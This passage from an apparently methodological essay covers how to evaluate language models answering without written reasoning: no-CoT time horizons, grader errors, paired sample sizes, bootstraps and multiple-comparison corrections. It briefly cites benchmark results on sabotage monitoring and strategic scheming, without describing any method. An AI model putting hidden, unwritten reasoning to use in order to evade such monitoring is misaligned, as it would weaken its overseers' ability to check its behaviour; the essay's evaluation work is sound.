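Another approach is to estimate a no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. Redwood Research estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, but used a model to estimate the human times. If those times are twice as long as the real ones, the estimated horizon is also twice its real value.

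The newest figures are much higher. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. It also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

Astra's range depends heavily on the assumption that it would score zero on ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, which the researchers added because the existing tasks were too easy. Without these benchmarks, the median estimate was 7.2 hours, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound. One commenter objected that Astra might solve about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers agree that the lack of longer tasks is a serious limitation.

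The improvement itself doesn't depend on that assumption. Without a written trace, GPT-5.5 scored 39% on the competition mathematics problems and Astra scored 77%. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. But a single horizon doesn't show how much performance varies between tasks. Among benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours on a test of monitoring for sabotage.

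The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. Subramani estimates that people who know the relevant facts could answer the multi-step factual questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often fails these questions. A mathematics problem may take a person half an hour but consist of parts that a model can work on in parallel. Both studies also rely on OpenAI's report that Astra used no reasoning tokens.

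### Graders that favour one arm

A grader that searches the whole output for the right answer will accept some wrong ones. If the right answer is 9, it accepts "19", and it accepts a trace that mentions 9 and then concludes with 8. Written traces contain more numbers than direct answers, so this error raises their scores more.

Wang and Reid report that, in an early phase of their project, they found false-positive rates of 50% to 64% when they compared simple string matching with language-model judges. Most checks in their study test whether two traces match, so these rates may not apply to grading final answers.

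The effect of a given error rate is easy to calculate. If a is the true accuracy, m is the share of right answers the grader rejects and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time both with and without a trace, and the grader never rejects a right answer. If the grader accepts 2% of the wrong direct answers and 10% of the wrong answers with traces, the measured scores are 60.8% and 64.0%. The apparent gain of 3.2 points comes entirely from the grader's errors. Errors that occur at the same rate in both arms make real gains look smaller. If the grader accepted half of the wrong answers in both arms, an improvement from 40% to 60% would look like one from 70% to 80%.

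Graders also reject correct answers in unexpected formats, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. In Wang and Reid's comparison of short and long traces, two of the five distilled DeepSeek models no longer showed a significant gain with a grader that recognised different ways of typing the same mathematics.

A language-model judge has its own biases. When Wang and Reid checked their rewrites, the classifier accepted 28.8% of concise rewrites and 12.9% of verbose ones in one set of GSM8K problems. The judge instead accepted verbose rewrites more often than concise ones. The estimated benefit of verbosity was three to four times as large with the classifier as with the judge. Restricting the analysis to rewrites that both accepted roughly halved the effects.

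Judges can disagree often without changing the result. On three tasks without arithmetic, a second judge from another developer agreed only weakly with the first about individual rewrites, but the estimated effect had the same sign in all 24 comparisons. The second judge accepted more of both the concise and the verbose rewrites, so most of the extra acceptances cancelled out.

Format changes can look like reasoning effects. A filler that makes the model abandon the short answer format can cut its score to almost zero, as it did for one Qwen model on multiplication. Hagendorff and Fabi's test has a subtler format problem. Software must identify the answer's language from at most ten tokens, but an answer such as "Paris" is the same in English, German and French.

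The evaluator can measure format errors directly by giving the model the answer and asking the model to repeat it under each arm's instructions. If the model repeats it correctly 99% of the time in one arm and 94% in the other, format alone could account for about 5 points of the difference in their scores. The evaluator should hide from the grader which arm each answer came from, and a person should check a random sample from each arm.

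### How many questions are enough

Giving both conditions the same questions makes small differences much easier to detect. Questions that the model gets right in both conditions, or wrong in both, don't affect the difference between the scores. Only the questions on which the conditions disagree matter. If d is the share of such questions and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is approximately

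n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Suppose the evaluator expects the conditions to disagree on 15% of questions and wants to detect a 3-point difference:

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.386)² / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300

With 1,300 questions, the conditions should disagree on about 195. The better condition would be right on about 117 of these and the other on about 78, a lead of 39 questions, or 3 percentage points. If each condition used separate questions and accuracy was around 60%, the evaluator would need roughly 4,100 questions per condition to detect the same difference.

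The table shows how many paired questions other cases would need.

| Difference to detect | Conditions disagree on 10% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |

Many common benchmarks are too small to detect the effects in this field. If two conditions disagree on 15% of questions, MATH-500 can reliably detect differences of about 5 points, and GPQA-Diamond, with 198 questions, can detect differences of about 8. Wang's winning margins were all below 4 points. Testing whether two factors interact takes even more questions because it means subtracting one difference from another. It takes about twice as many if the two differences vary independently and by similar amounts.

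Small samples can also hide real differences. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on 500 GSM8K problems. Both scored 61%, and the abstract reports "zero accuracy benefit" from scaling up on this subset, though the paper notes that the result needs checking on the full benchmark. If the scores are treated as unpaired, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the larger model could still be usefully better. To conclude that two conditions are equivalent, an evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as ±3 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

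The reported scores are 58.5% for direct answers and 68.5% with a step-by-step prompt. Neither score is possible with one answer to each of 500 problems, since 58.5% of 500 is 292.5 and 68.5% is 342.5. A report should state how many questions each comparison used.

### Repeated samples are not new questions

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so sampling each question several times gives a more precise result. The benefit has a limit, because more samples can't reduce the variation between questions. For n questions with k samples each in both conditions, the standard error of the difference is

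√((v_between + v_within / k) / n)

Here v_between is how much the true difference varies from question to question, and v_within is the variation from random sampling. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.10, and there are 500 questions. One sample per question gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and five samples give 1.2. Even unlimited samples per question couldn't bring it below 1.0.

Redwood Research asked two models for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, and both were right 128 times out of 128. This shows that they answer that question reliably, but it is almost no evidence of how they would do on similar questions. Subramani's 540 samples per model likewise come from only 24 prompts, several of which are variations on one another.

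Treating related answers as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. Hagendorff and Fabi's 4,000 items are 2,000 items in two orders, but their statistical test treats all 4,000 as independent, which overstates the evidence. The test also treats the models as if they had answered different items, which may understate it. GPT-4.5's 7.5-point lead would be significant even with half as many items, but smaller gaps might not be.

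A question-clustered bootstrap avoids the first problem. The software repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all the samples from each question together. It recalculates the difference each time, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Wang and Reid did this 10,000 times for their pairs of natural traces. For generated tasks, all the questions about one graph should also stay together.

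### Trying many prompts and fillers

If an evaluator tests 20 useless fillers at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula rises to about 3.02, which raises the number of questions needed from 1,300 to about 2,500. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

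The filler results for Astra show why it matters to correct for multiple comparisons. The LessWrong post tests up to five lengths of filler on nine benchmarks, in 42 comparisons. The 95% interval clearly excludes zero in 16 of them, while chance alone would produce about two. About nine remain after a Bonferroni correction, estimated from the published intervals. Four of these are gains on competition mathematics, four are gains on a hashing task, and one is a 14-point drop on a test of strategic scheming, with the shortest filler. A 3.7-point gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't survive the correction, although it would have looked convincing if reported alone.

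The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by using separate questions to choose a single filler or prompt, because the final test then needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The report should still list everything the evaluator tried, including the versions that failed.
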